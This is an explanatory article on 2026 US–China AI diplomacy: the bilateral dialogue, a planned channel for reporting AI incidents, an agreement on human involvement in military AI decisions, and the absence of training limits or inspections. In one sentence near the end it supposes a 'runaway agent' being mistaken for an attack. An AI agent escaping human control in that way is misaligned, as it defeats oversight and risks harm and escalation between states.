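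China's President Xi Jinping wants AI to be safe and widely available. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". But in July he urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their AI capabilities. Open models would make a later halt harder to enforce. Xi could also support safety rules without accepting a freeze on China's progress.

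### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

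Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits how the military uses AI, so either country could comply with it and still train more capable models.

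BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It doesn't explain what these are, and Bessent's account doesn't mention any agreement that broad, so the claim needs confirmation from one of the governments.

An incident channel would help with a future halt, because the two governments would get used to sharing bad news. It could also keep either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But neither has announced a limit on training, a register of chips or any inspections, and the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi this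 year. The two leaders' tariff truce is also unresolved, and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
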